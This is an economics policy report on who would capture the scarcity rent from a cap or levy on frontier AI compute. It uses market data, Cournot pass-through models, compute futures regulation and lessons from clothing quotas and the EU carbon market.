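The real market has several large owners of compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the compute that chip makers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Roughly three-quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, AI chips that it designs itself.

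These figures overstate the hyperscalers' share of the rental market, because the companies use much of their compute themselves. For example, Meta uses AI chips to recommend advertisements, and Google divides its chips among its own AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers.

### Who owns the chips that developers use

| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Where it comes from |
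|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mainly Amazon and Google, joined by SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The quantities are Epoch AI's central estimates, and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, together used almost half of the total. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

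Both companies have shown interest in owning more of their compute, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. But a developer can get dedicated chips without owning them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal, not yet confirmed at the time, in which investors would set up a separate company to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. That company would own the chips without being a developer or a conventional cloud provider, so a governing body would have to consider such owners when deciding who must hold permits.

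### How sellers set the price

| Way of selling | Who sets the price | Who bears a change in the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term contract | Provider and developer, in private talks | If the price is fixed, the developer loses when the market falls and the provider misses out when it rises |
| On-demand rental | Provider, by posting a rate | Customer, almost at once; the provider also risks having idle chips |
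| Resale | Reseller, within the limits that competition allows | Reseller, until it has resold the compute |
| Matching by a broker | Buyer and seller | Buyer and seller; the broker risks only its fee |
| Auction or exchange | Bids from buyers and offers from sellers | Anyone who still has compute to buy or sell |

Long-term contracts matter most to frontier developers. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Felix Salmon (2025) writes that such deals start when an executive at an AI company calls Amazon or CoreWeave and asks for a price. He argues that this makes it hard for customers to shop around and gives sellers extra pricing power.

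A long contract may protect a developer less than its length suggests. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If a cap raised the price of compute, SpaceX could demand more money by threatening to leave, so Anthropic could count on the old price for only about three months. If the price collapsed, Anthropic could use the same threat to seek a lower price.

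The terms of larger deals are harder to find. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's two largest contracts, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of much bigger totals. A governing body would need to see the contracts to know who was gaining from a cap.

These contracts also include little about how the developer will use the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. A provider could therefore sell the same hour of compute for training or for answering customers, and only one of those uses might need a permit.

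On-demand customers can leave at any time, but chips may not be available when they need them. Resellers and marketplaces serve customers who want smaller amounts of compute or want to compare offers.

Brokers and resellers are small compared with the owners of capacity. The main suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic all own large numbers of chips and deal with the developers directly. A broker might still profit from finding scarce chips for a startup, but it is unlikely to collect a large share of what frontier developers spend.

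### What an hour costs

IntuitionLabs found in September 2026 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft listed on-demand prices of about $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour, while specialist clouds and marketplaces listed $1.99 to $6.79. Some of the difference may pay for better reliability or extra services, and some may exist because customers find it hard to leave a large cloud, but price lists alone don't show how much each contributes.

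Frontier developers probably pay much less than the hyperscalers' list prices. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate during 2025, Epoch AI's estimates imply that it averaged about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or 7.9 billion hours over the year. Dividing OpenAI's $16.3 billion of cloud spending by those hours gives about $2 an hour, with a plausible range of $1.80 to $2.50 from uncertainty about the fleet's size alone.

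Clouds also earn money from developers beyond the hourly price of compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute and reportedly gives the clouds about half of its gross margin on those sales, which came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft, by contrast, ran OpenAI's models on its own compute and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received none of that revenue.

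If a law held down the hourly price of compute, a cloud provider could ask for a larger share of a developer's sales instead. An auditor looking only at rental prices would miss this.

High rental prices don't guarantee high profits either. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist cloud, was worth more than $50 billion in September 2025, but Salmon reported that its losses were on course to grow tenfold that year, to $650 million. A fast-growing cloud company has to pay for chips and buildings before most of the rent comes in. Salmon's forecast predates the 2026 price rises, so CoreWeave's older chips may since have become much more profitable.

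### Market power

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, warns in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that dominant sellers may have significant power over prices and may offer some customers better terms than others. These views are preliminary, and the CFTC asks for data on market concentration but doesn't provide any.

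The largest buyers have some power too. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is almost certainly OpenAI. Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Anthropic had about 58% of Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025.

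Amazon would struggle to replace a customer of that size quickly, and Anthropic would struggle to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere. The price they negotiate depends on how badly each needs the other, so it could be well above or below the competitive price. The simple monopoly in the invented example, where the seller sets a price and customers decide how much to buy, therefore describes frontier contracts poorly, though it may fit small customers better.

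### Suppliers that are also investors and competitors

Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and in April 2026 committed up to $25 billion more, most of it dependent on milestones. In return, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital.

A provider that owns part of a developer has less reason to overcharge it. If the provider owns a tenth of the developer and charges it an extra $1 an hour, it loses about ten cents through its shares and gains only 90 cents. A stake of that size wouldn't remove the incentive to overcharge, but it would make the hourly price a less complete measure of what each side gets from the deal. The provider could also charge a high price for compute and offer generous investment terms, or the reverse.

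Google rents compute to Anthropic while its own lab, Google DeepMind, develops competing models. SpaceX also rents to Anthropic and, according to its prospectus, is training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the two data-centre complexes where Anthropic rents capacity. Both companies could withhold chips from a competitor, but at current prices they seem to prefer the rent. SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by ending the Anthropic contract.

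A cap could change that calculation. Without one, SpaceX can rent chips to Anthropic and buy more for itself, although it may have to wait for them. If SpaceX held a fixed number of permits and couldn't buy more, every permitted hour it sold to Anthropic would be an hour it couldn't use for Grok. A company in that position might hold on to permits to weaken a rival, as Misiolek and Elder described for pollution permits.

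### Whether chips are scarce already

According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU early in 2026, and customers who had chips refused to give them up even after providers raised prices. Gan reports that Anthropic has said demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity.

A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. The price reached its low in October 2025, then rose almost 40% over the next five months. An ageing chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive, so the rise is also strong evidence of a shortage.

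The shortage probably starts in chip production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The supply of processors was not a limit. Price rises since then suggest that supply hadn't caught up by the autumn of 2026.

However, frontier developers haven't reached a fixed limit on their compute. Most of the world's AI compute goes to other users, and OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their share by paying for more of it. Epoch AI expects the leading developers could have a much larger share within a few years. After that, their compute couldn't grow much faster than the total supply of chips. A chip shortage would then limit frontier development even without a cap.

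Who earns the existing scarcity rent depends mainly on when each contract was signed. Suppose a specialist cloud rented out an H100 for a year at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March 2026, the same contract would have cost a new customer 65 cents an hour more, or about $5,700 per chip over a year. The existing customer keeps that difference until the contract ends, and the cloud can collect it on renewal.

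Cloud providers gain less on chips they buy during the shortage, because chip and memory makers can raise their prices too. A provider with a large stock of older chips and many contracts about to expire is in the best position. A developer with several years left on a contract at a low fixed price also does well.

The invented example shows how large this existing rent could be. If there were only enough chips for 7 billion hours a year, users would bid the price up to $5 an hour even without a cap. Chip owners, or customers with old contracts, would already be keeping $3 an hour, or $21 billion a year. A governing body that then introduced a cap of 6 billion hours would be wrong to attribute the whole $24 billion gap to its policy.

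### Attempts to trade compute as a commodity

Several companies want to replace private quotes with public prices. Auctionomics, co-founded by the Nobel-winning auction designer Paul Milgrom, is working with OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, to create an auction for compute. In September 2025 they hinted that it would open soon.

Compute is difficult to auction because customers want different things. One developer might need a thousand chips for ten uninterrupted days, while another could pause its work whenever someone else needed the chips urgently. The plan is to use a combinatorial auction, in which customers bid for whole packages and can list alternatives, such as fewer B200s (a newer Nvidia chip) or more H100s at a slightly lower price. The auction then selects the combination of bids that makes the best use of the chips.

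The same design could help under a cap. Chips and permits are each useless to a developer without the other, so it might want to bid for them together.

An easy resale market would also let any customer with spare compute sell it. That should reduce the power of large providers, although Salmon notes that better trading could increase demand faster than supply and raise margins instead.

Price indices are more developed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indices for Nvidia's H100, A100 and B200 chips. SemiAnalysis collects prices from large clouds, specialist clouds, marketplaces and resellers, adds surveys of contract prices, and takes a weighted average.

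A levy set as a percentage of the market price would raise noticeably different amounts depending on whether the governing body used advertised or transaction prices. In mid-October 2026 the advertised price of an H100 was 29% above the price in actual transactions with specialist clouds. EconoTimes notes that the advertised figure came from only 36 listings.

Exchanges hope to use such indices for futures, contracts that fix a price in advance. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), a large US derivatives exchange, announced two contracts based on indices from the data company Silicon Data, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each contract would cover a month's rent for one GPU, or about $2,000 for an H100 at the October transaction price.

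Suppose a developer expects to rent an H100 next month and buys a contract at $2.74 an hour. If the index rises to $3.74, the developer pays about $730 more in rent but receives about $730 from the contract. A cloud provider could sell the same contract to protect itself against a fall in prices. The contracts would settle in cash, so neither would need to deliver chips.

CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. Two other exchange operators, ICE and Architect, are developing contracts based on different indices (Chmiel 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). On 21 August the CFTC opened a 60-day public consultation. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review, given that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards'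 on compute futures*).

At the end of August, no compute futures had final CFTC approval or were trading on a US exchange, according to the law firm Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), although traders could already use futures contracts with no end date on offshore markets. CME then missed its launch date because it didn't have approval in time, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. By 29 October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

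The CFTC's main difficulty is that US exchanges may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. Most spending on compute happens in private deals, so an index may depend on a few visible prices. Some indices also use cloud providers' posted rates. The CFTC asks how an exchange could stop a provider from moving an index by changing its posted rate or by sending chips to a marketplace that the index covers. A provider that held futures could profit from moving the index even if few customers paid the posted rate.

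Futures would also let traders bet on a cap before it took effect. Someone who learned early that a cap was coming could buy futures and profit when the price rose, without owning a chip or a permit. That profit would come from whoever sold the futures, so it wouldn't reduce what the governing body received from an auction.

But these traders would need to know which companies had to hold the permits. In the invented example, the index would rise to $6 only if cloud providers had to hold them, because developers that bought their own permits would still rent compute at $2.

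Brokers may find permits easier to profit from than compute because permits can be stored. A broker that rents chips and can't find a customer today loses today's GPU-hours for good, but it could hold an unsold permit at no cost until the permit expired. If the governing body let companies save permits from one year to the next, a broker could build up a stock and wait for the price to rise.

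## How an intermediary changes the split of the rent

In the invented example, the governing body receives the full $24 billion from a levy or an auction, and cloud providers keep it all if they get the permits free. Both results depend on strong competition and on providers always being able to supply another hour for $2. In the real market, a few companies own most of the chips, and chips were scarce in 2026.

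Economists have studied emission taxes and permits under monopoly and oligopoly since the 1960s, and Requate (2005) surveys this work. Nobody appears to have modelled a compute cap or levy with a cloud provider between the governing body and the AI developer. Growiec and colleagues compare compute permits with taxes but deliberately leave markups and monopoly power unspecified.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) present the closest model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. One company owns an AI model and the computers it runs on, and two competing firms pay to adapt the model and build products with it. In this setup, a compute subsidy helps the final customers only when compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Falling compute costs raise the model owner's profits but can lower those of the two firms. A levy raises costs, so it might do the opposite, but the paper doesn't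 study levies.

### Three clouds that hold back supply

Suppose three identical cloud providers supply all the compute. Each decides how many hours to sell, taking the other two's sales as given, which is known as Cournot competition. If each provider sells q billion hours, the price is 12 − 3q dollars. Selling one more hour brings in that price but slightly lowers the price of the provider's other hours, so it adds 12 − 4q dollars to revenue. Each provider stops when this equals the $2 cost, at q = 2.5.

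Even with no policy, then, they sell 7.5 billion hours at $4.50 each and earn $18.75 billion above cost. With a levy of t dollars an hour, total sales become

Q = ¾ × (10 − t)

A levy of $2 an hour is enough to cut the total to 6 billion hours. Users pay $6 an hour, as they would under competition, but the governing body receives only $12 billion, and the providers keep the other $12 billion. If the governing body charged the $4 needed in a competitive market, it would collect $18 billion and leave the providers $6.75 billion. But users would buy only 4.5 billion hours at $7.50, a much deeper cut than it intended.

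Auctioning 6 billion permits leads to the same $12 billion split if each provider takes the permit price and its rivals' sales as given, because the providers together then want exactly 6 billion permits at $2 each.

That assumption is less convincing for an auction than for a levy. The number of permits is fixed, so if one provider turns down a permit, another will probably buy and use it. Total sales stay at 6 billion hours and the price stays at $6 whoever buys the permit. A provider that understands this should be willing to pay nearly $4, and strong bidding could bring in almost the whole $24 billion. An auction could therefore raise more than a levy, or much less if the three providers barely compete, so the $12 billion figure is a useful middle case rather than a prediction.

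With free permits, the providers earn $24 billion, $5.25 billion more than before the cap. Without the cap, each provider sold more than was best for their combined profit, because it ignored how its sales lowered its rivals' prices. A cartel of the three would have sold 5 billion hours and earned $25 billion, so a cap with free permits brings them close to a cartel's profit without collusion.

Providers that bought their permits at $2 each would earn $6.75 billion less than before the cap, and might ask for compensation. *Emissions trading with profit-neutral permit allocations* (Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, 2013) found that a permit market usually has a limited effect on an industry's profits, so firms don't need all their permits free to maintain their profits. In the invented example, a fixed grant of about 3.4 billion permits would make up the loss, and the governing body could sell the other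 2.6 billion for $5.25 billion.

The governing body could also collect part of the providers' $12 billion through a rent tax, which applies to unusually high profits. Faivre and Cen suggest such taxes for AI firms that benefit from scarce inputs or weak competition. A provider that keeps half its excess profit still does best by selling the same number of hours, so a 50% rent tax would raise another $6 billion without changing compute use. The main difficulty would be deciding what profit is normal for a company that buys chips years before it knows what they will earn.

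### How much of a levy developers pay

The share of a levy that sellers add to their price is the pass-through. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the standard formula for a competitive market:

ρ = 1 / (1 + ε_D/ε_S)

where ρ is the pass-through, and ε_D and ε_S measure how strongly demand and supply respond to price. If providers can always supply another hour for $2, ε_S is infinite and pass-through is 100%. The three providers above pass on only 75%, so a $2 levy raises the price by $1.50, from $4.50 to $6.

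Although the providers pass on only part of the levy, developers still lose $10.1 billion, and the providers lose $6.75 billion. Together they lose nearly $5 billion more than the governing body collects, because the levy makes compute scarcer in a market where the providers were already restricting supply.

Weyl and Fabinger also derive pass-through for imperfect competition. When each hour costs the same to supply and the strength of competition doesn't change, their formula simplifies to

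ρ = 1 / (1 + θk)

Here θ is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under monopoly and one-third for three Cournot providers, while k depends on the curvature of demand. If demand is a straight line, k is 1, which gives the 75% pass-through. If a 1% rise in price always reduces use by 2%, k is −½ and pass-through is 120%. Pass-through above 100% is called over-shifting, and *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) notes that imperfect competition makes it possible.

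Over-shifting doesn't necessarily make providers richer, though it may look like profiteering. With demand of this second kind, a $2 levy raises the price from $2.40 to $4.80. The providers' margin doubles from 40 to 80 cents an hour, but they sell only a quarter as many hours, so their profit halves.

Cloud providers could gain from the levy if developers were less sensitive to price. Suppose a 1% price rise reduced use by only 0.8%, perhaps because each developer feared falling behind its rivals. A $2 levy on each hour would then double the price from $3.43 to $6.86 and raise the providers' profit by about 15%, much as if the providers had agreed to raise prices together. The governing body would still receive $2 for every hour sold, but it would have to explain why its policy was increasing cloud companies' profits.

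An exemption from the levy can also be very profitable. If one of the three providers in the original example is exempt from the $2 levy, perhaps because the law doesn't reach its data centres, its sales rise from 2.5 billion hours before the levy to 3.5 billion, and its profit rises from $6.25 billion to $12.25 billion. The governing body collects $6 billion instead of the $12 billion it would collect if all three paid, and total use is 6.5 billion hours.

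### When developers have to buy the permits

Under a levy, the split doesn't depend on whether the provider or the developer sends the money to the governing body. If the three providers owe the $2, they charge $6 an hour, and if developers owe it, the providers charge $4. The engineer and economist Fleeming Jenkin worked this out for competitive markets in the 1870s, and Weyl and Fabinger show that it also holds under monopoly and oligopoly.

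Permits carry no such guarantee, because a monopoly provider can raise its price until the permits are worthless, as Bhagwati's single foreign supplier can. Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, found that auctions of import licences raise nothing when the supplier is a monopolist that can charge a separate price in the restricted market. If the governing body in the invented example sold permits for only 4 billion hours, a single provider would charge developers the full $8 they were willing to pay.

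With a $2 levy, the provider would also choose to sell 4 billion hours, and developers would again pay $8 an hour. But the governing body would receive $8 billion. It could get the same result by refusing to sell any permit for less than $2.

Krishna found that the revenue can still vanish when the seller must charge the same price in every market, unless the limit is tight. The example can be extended with a second group of customers who have the same demand as the developers but no cap, and whom the provider must charge the same price. Without a cap on developers, the provider charges both groups $7 an hour. With developers capped at 4 billion hours, it charges both groups $8, and permits are again worthless. With a cap of 2 billion hours, developers would pay $10 an hour in total, but the provider still charges only $8 because a higher price would lose too many of its other customers.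 Permits then sell for $2 an hour and raise $4 billion.

The companion paper *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas* (Krishna, 1990) shows that giving sellers part of the auction revenue weakens their incentive to raise prices, so permits regain value. In the two-group example with a cap of 4 billion hours, a provider that received three-quarters of the revenue would lower its price to $7.50. Permits would sell for 50 cents, and the governing body would keep $0.5 billion. A levy of $1.33 an hour would hold developers to the same 4 billion hours but raise $5.3 billion.

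### When chips are already scarce

Now suppose the providers compete with each other, but there are only enough chips for 5 billion hours a year, while the cap is still 6 billion. Users bid the price up to $7. Because there are more permits than the chips can use, nobody needs to pay for one. Chip owners keep $5 an hour, or $25 billion, even if the governing body auctions every permit.

A $4 levy leaves the price at $7. If chip owners added the levy to the price and charged $11, users would buy only 1 billion hours and most of the chips would sit idle. Chip owners do better by accepting $3 an hour after the levy. The governing body collects $20 billion and chip owners keep $5 billion above cost. In the formula for a competitive market, ε_S is zero, so pass-through is zero too.

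The levy discourages new data centres. The first new chips would earn $5 an hour more than they cost without the levy, but only $1 more with it. Chip owners would eventually expand to 6 billion hours in either case, but they would have less reason to hurry under the levy. If finishing a data centre a year early added $2 to the cost of each hour, doing so would be worthwhile only without the levy. A governing body that wants slower AI development might welcome the delay. Chip makers would probably bear part of the levy, since they can't charge as much for chips that earn their owners less.

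Permits suddenly become valuable once the supply of chips exceeds the cap. Suppose capacity grows to 7 billion hours, and only 50 cents of the $2 hourly cost is for electricity and other running expenses. Owners have already spent the rest on hardware and buildings. Under the cap, a seventh of the chips must sit idle. Users pay $6 an hour, so an owner would pay up to $5.50 for a permit to keep a chip running. An auction could then raise $33 billion, while chip owners would not recover the cost of their hardware. Large owners that foresaw this would have good reason to stop building just short of the cap.

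With the $4 levy and the same 7 billion hours of capacity, the price would be $5. Owners would keep $1 an hour after the levy, which is more than their running costs, so they would use every chip. The levy would raise $28 billion, but use would fall to 6 billion hours only as chips wore out and owners chose not to replace them.

These swings are probably larger than a real cap on frontier compute would cause, because idle chips in the example have no other use. A real cloud provider could rent its idle chips to customers outside the cap.

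### Fixed-price contracts

A levy has the same effect whoever is charged only if prices can adjust, and a fixed-price contract temporarily prevents that. Suppose a developer has a contract for 1 billion hours at $2 an hour, and the governing body then charges cloud providers $4 an hour. The governing body receives $4 billion in every case, but who loses it depends on the contract and the law. If the contract doesn't let the provider pass on new taxes, the provider does. If it does let the provider pass them on, or if the law makes the developer pay, the developer loses the money instead.

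When permits are given out free, who gets their value depends on the contract between the provider and its customer. A provider that received free permits but had promised to supply compute at $2 couldn't collect the $4. Its customer would keep that money until the contract ended.

An old contract can also leave compute with a developer who values it less than another would. A developer paying $2 an hour has no reason to drop a project worth $3 an hour, even though another developer would pay $6. If the contract allows resale, the developer can make more by selling the hour than by using it. Resale would put the compute to better use, but it would also let the developer keep the profit from its low contract price.

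### Selling permits and compute together

A cloud provider could include a permit in the price of each hour of compute. In a competitive market this would only be a convenience, because the bundle would cost $6 and a developer that already had a permit could rent compute alone for $2.

Bundling permits with compute could let providers take rent from developers if they refused to sell compute separately. Suppose the governing body gives all 6 billion permits to developers so that they keep the $24 billion in rent. Developers that couldn't use their permits directly would have to sell them to the providers, the only buyers with a use for them. If the providers paid $1 for each permit and charged $6 for the bundle, they would collect $18 billion of that rent. Each provider would want to offer slightly more than $1 to get extra permits, so the scheme would work only if one provider dominated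 the market or several coordinated.

Bundling can also defeat a levy set as a percentage of the price of compute. A 200% levy on a $2 hour brings in $4. If the provider lists the compute at $1 and charges another $1 for data storage that the customer has to buy with it, the levy falls to $2. The full price drops from $6 to $4, and developers use 8 billion hours instead of 6 billion. A fixed sum per GPU-hour avoids this problem. Faivre and Cen nevertheless think a percentage may be more natural for a tax on compute purchases, because some compute is worth more than other compute. A governing body could get most of that benefit by setting a separate fixed charge for each type of chip.

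### What a broker earns

Suppose the governing body gives 5 billion free permits to one group of developers and 1 billion to another, and the two groups have equally valuable uses for compute. Neither group is large enough to control the price. If trading cost nothing, the first group would sell 2 billion permits to the second at $4 each. A broker that bought those permits at $3.90 and sold them at $4.10 would earn the 20-cent spread on each, or $0.4 billion in total. That is less than 2% of the $24 billion that all the permits are worth, and part of it would cover the broker's costs. If the broker spent 15 cents a permit finding buyers, only $0.1 billion would be rent.

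The spread would reduce trading from 2 billion permits to 1.95 billion, because trading the last 50 million would gain developers less than 20 cents a permit. Those trades would have been worth only about $5 million in total.

Trading without a broker could cost developers much more. If they had to search for each other at a cost of $1.50 a permit, they would trade only 1.6 billion permits. They would spend $2.4 billion on searching and lose another $0.3 billion in value from the trades they no longer made. Paying the broker's fee instead saves them more than $2 billion.

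*Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits* (Stavins, 1995) analysed how transaction costs affect permit markets. Stavins's summary in Resources, *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control*, counts a broker's margin as a transaction cost but explains that brokers can lower the total cost of trading by matching buyers with sellers. Brokers can also forecast prices, help firms with the rules and take on risk by holding permits. Most of the burden of the broker's fee falls on the side of the market that finds it harder to adjust, whoever formally pays. The two groups of developers in the example are equally flexible, so each bears 10 cents.

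When trading is costly, the initial allocation can affect which developers end up with the permits, depending on how the fee varies with the size of the trade. If the fee per permit is the same for small and large trades, the permits end up with the same developers whatever the starting grants. In the example, trading always stops when the buyers' next permit is worth 20 cents more than the sellers'. If large trades get a discount, a worse starting allocation can lead to a better final one, because firms trade enough to qualify for the lower fee.

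Some permit markets have worked much better than others. According to Resources, administrative requirements almost wiped out the possible gains from trading water-pollution permits on Wisconsin's Fox River. A market for lead in petrol worked well in the 1980s, with few formalities and refineries that were used to dealing with each other. Kerr and Maré's *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets*, which studied 30 large oil companies in that market, found that refineries generally traded efficiently but were less likely to trade when theory suggested that their trading costs would be high. Trading problems are common across permit markets, according to Baudry et al. (2020). Frontier developers and their cloud providers already negotiate regularly, which makes them more like the refineries, but a market with few traders could still struggle.

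If the governing body auctions the permits, the broker's spread comes out of public revenue. Suppose small developers account for a third of demand and buy through a broker that adds 20 cents a permit, while the rest buy directly. The fee leads small developers to want slightly fewer permits, so the auction price settles at about $3.93. The governing body receives $23.6 billion, which is $0.4 billion less than it would without the broker, and the broker gets most of the difference. A levy needs no permit broker, although small developers might still pay a reseller to find them chips. The governing body also has to pay to collect a levy, and this could easily cost more than a few cents an hour if it had to audit every data centre.

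### Losses that only permits create

A governing body can lose far more to intermediaries by selling permits too cheaply. Suppose it sells all 6 billion to competitive cloud providers at a fixed price of $1. Users still pay $6 an hour, so the governing body receives $6 billion and whoever gets the permits, in this case the providers, keeps $18 billion. If the governing body charges a $1 levy instead, users pay $3 an hour and buy 9 billion hours, which is 3 billion over the cap. It collects $9 billion and the providers gain nothing.

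An auction can produce the same loss by accident. If only three providers take part and each bids for 2 billion permits, there are enough permits to fill every bid, and the price falls to the governing body's minimum. A provider that tried to win more would raise the price of all its permits, so it may prefer not to. With no minimum price, the three could collect the entire $24 billion.

Brokers could help prevent this. A broker that expected permits to sell for $1 and be worth $4 would have a strong reason to bid $2, and another broker would then have a reason to bid $3. Keeping brokers out of the auction to stop them profiting could therefore cost the governing body much more than their spreads would.

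If a large holder withholds permits to raise their price after the auction, the governing body receives none of that increase either.

| Invented example, per year | GPU-hours | Price to users, per hour | Governing body receives | Intermediaries keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive clouds, $4 levy or competitive auction | 6 billion | $6 | $24 billion | $0 |
| Competitive clouds, permits sold to them at $1 | 6 billion | $6 | $6 billion | $18 billion |
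| Competitive clouds, free permits | 6 billion | $6 | $0 | $24 billion |
| Auction, with a broker serving small developers | 6 billion | About $6 | $23.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Three Cournot clouds, no policy | 7.5 billion | $4.50 | $0 | $18.75 billion |
| Three Cournot clouds, $2 levy or permits auctioned at $2 | 6 billion | $6 | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Three Cournot clouds, $2 levy with one cloud exempt | 6.5 billion | $5.50 | $6 billion | $16.75 billion |
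| Three Cournot clouds, $4 levy | 4.5 billion | $7.50 | $18 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Three Cournot clouds, free permits | 6 billion | $6 | $0 | $24 billion |
| Chips for only 5 billion hours, cap of 6 billion with auction | 5 billion | $7 | $0 | $25 billion |
| Chips for only 5 billion hours, $4 levy | 5 billion | $7 | $20 billion | $5 billion |

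## Who collected the rent under earlier quotas

The best evidence on who would keep the rent from a compute cap comes from markets where governments have limited something valuable. Clothing quotas are useful because the buyers could be powerful, and Europe's carbon market is useful because it has used both free permits and auctions. US controls on AI chip exports are the closest match to a compute cap, but they have produced very little data.

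### Hong Kong's clothing licences

From 1974 to 1994, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement allowed rich countries to limit textile and clothing imports from individual exporting countries. Many quotas stayed in place until 2005. The quotas raised import prices. Exporting countries normally issued the licences, so when the United States restricted imports, foreign firms received the right to sell at the higher price. This transferred many billions of dollars to licence holders in East Asia and elsewhere.

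Hong Kong gave firms most of its export licences free, based on their past exports, and let firms trade them. A firm could sell a licence temporarily or give it up permanently, along with the claim to licences in later years. Trading set a market price for the right to export, which researchers could compare with the difference between Hong Kong and US clothing prices.

If both exporters and importers are competitive, the two should match:

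U = H + L + T

US importers are keeping part of the rent if the price of a garment in the United States is greater than the sum of its price in Hong Kong without a licence, the price of the licence, and the cost of tariffs and transport.

Kala Krishna, Refik Erzan and Ling Hui Tan tested this equation on US clothing imports from Hong Kong in *Rent Sharing In the Multi‐Fibre Arrangement* (1994). A quota category can include many different garments, so a gap in average prices might only mean that one place makes more expensive types of clothing, or better versions of the same types. They corrected for both problems and still found that US importers seemed to keep a substantial portion of the rent.

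Some made-up prices show how the test works. If a shirt costs $10 in Hong Kong, the licence $2, and tariffs and transport $3, it should sell for $15 in the United States. If it sells for $18, the total rent is $5, of which the licence holder gets $2 and the importer $3.

The importer's $3 might not all be rent, because a shop that orders shirts months ahead may have to sell some at a loss and needs to be paid for that risk. But the test could also understate what importers keep, because the licence price can include more than the value of exporting one shirt today. A licence may bring its owner more licences in future, and one valid all year lets its owner wait for a better order.

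The finding matters for compute because it means the price of a permit can be a poor measure of the rent. Suppose cloud providers in the invented example need permits for the 6 billion hours, and a few large developers use their bargaining power to hold the price of compute at $4 an hour instead of $6. A permit is then worth only $2 to a provider, so an auction would raise $12 billion. Someone looking only at permit prices would conclude that the cap had created $12 billion of rent, and would miss the other $12 billion kept by the developers.

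OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough customers for this to be plausible. But the body that set a compute cap could also sell the permits, whereas under the clothing quotas the United States mostly let the exporting countries decide whether to sell them. If developers bought the compute permits themselves, their power over cloud providers would no longer reduce the permits' value, though they could still try to hold down their bids.

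### Free carbon permits and electricity prices

When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, power companies received most of their permits free. In *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector* (2006), Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen used market data and models to estimate that the companies still passed on between 40% and 100% of the permits' value in electricity prices. They estimated that this added €3 to €18 per megawatt-hour, with larger increases where a more polluting plant set the price, and found that it gave power companies substantial windfall profits.

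Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant compared the Spanish wholesale electricity market before and after the scheme began. On average, a one-euro rise in emissions costs raised the price of electricity by more than 80 cents, according to NBER's *Pass-Through of Emissions Charges in Electricity Markets* (2014). Companies passed on more when demand was high. Fabra and Reguant also analysed companies' bids for more direct evidence of how they treated free permits, and found that companies bid as if using a permit cost them its full market price. A summary from UC3M, a university in Madrid, puts the companies' windfall at 80% of the cost of their emissions.

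How much a power plant gains depends on how much it pollutes and how many permits it has to buy. For each megawatt-hour, its profit changes by

ρmp − ep(1 − f)

where p is the permit price, ρ is the pass-through, m is the emissions of the plant that sets the electricity price, e is the emissions of the plant in question, and f is the share of its permits that it gets free.

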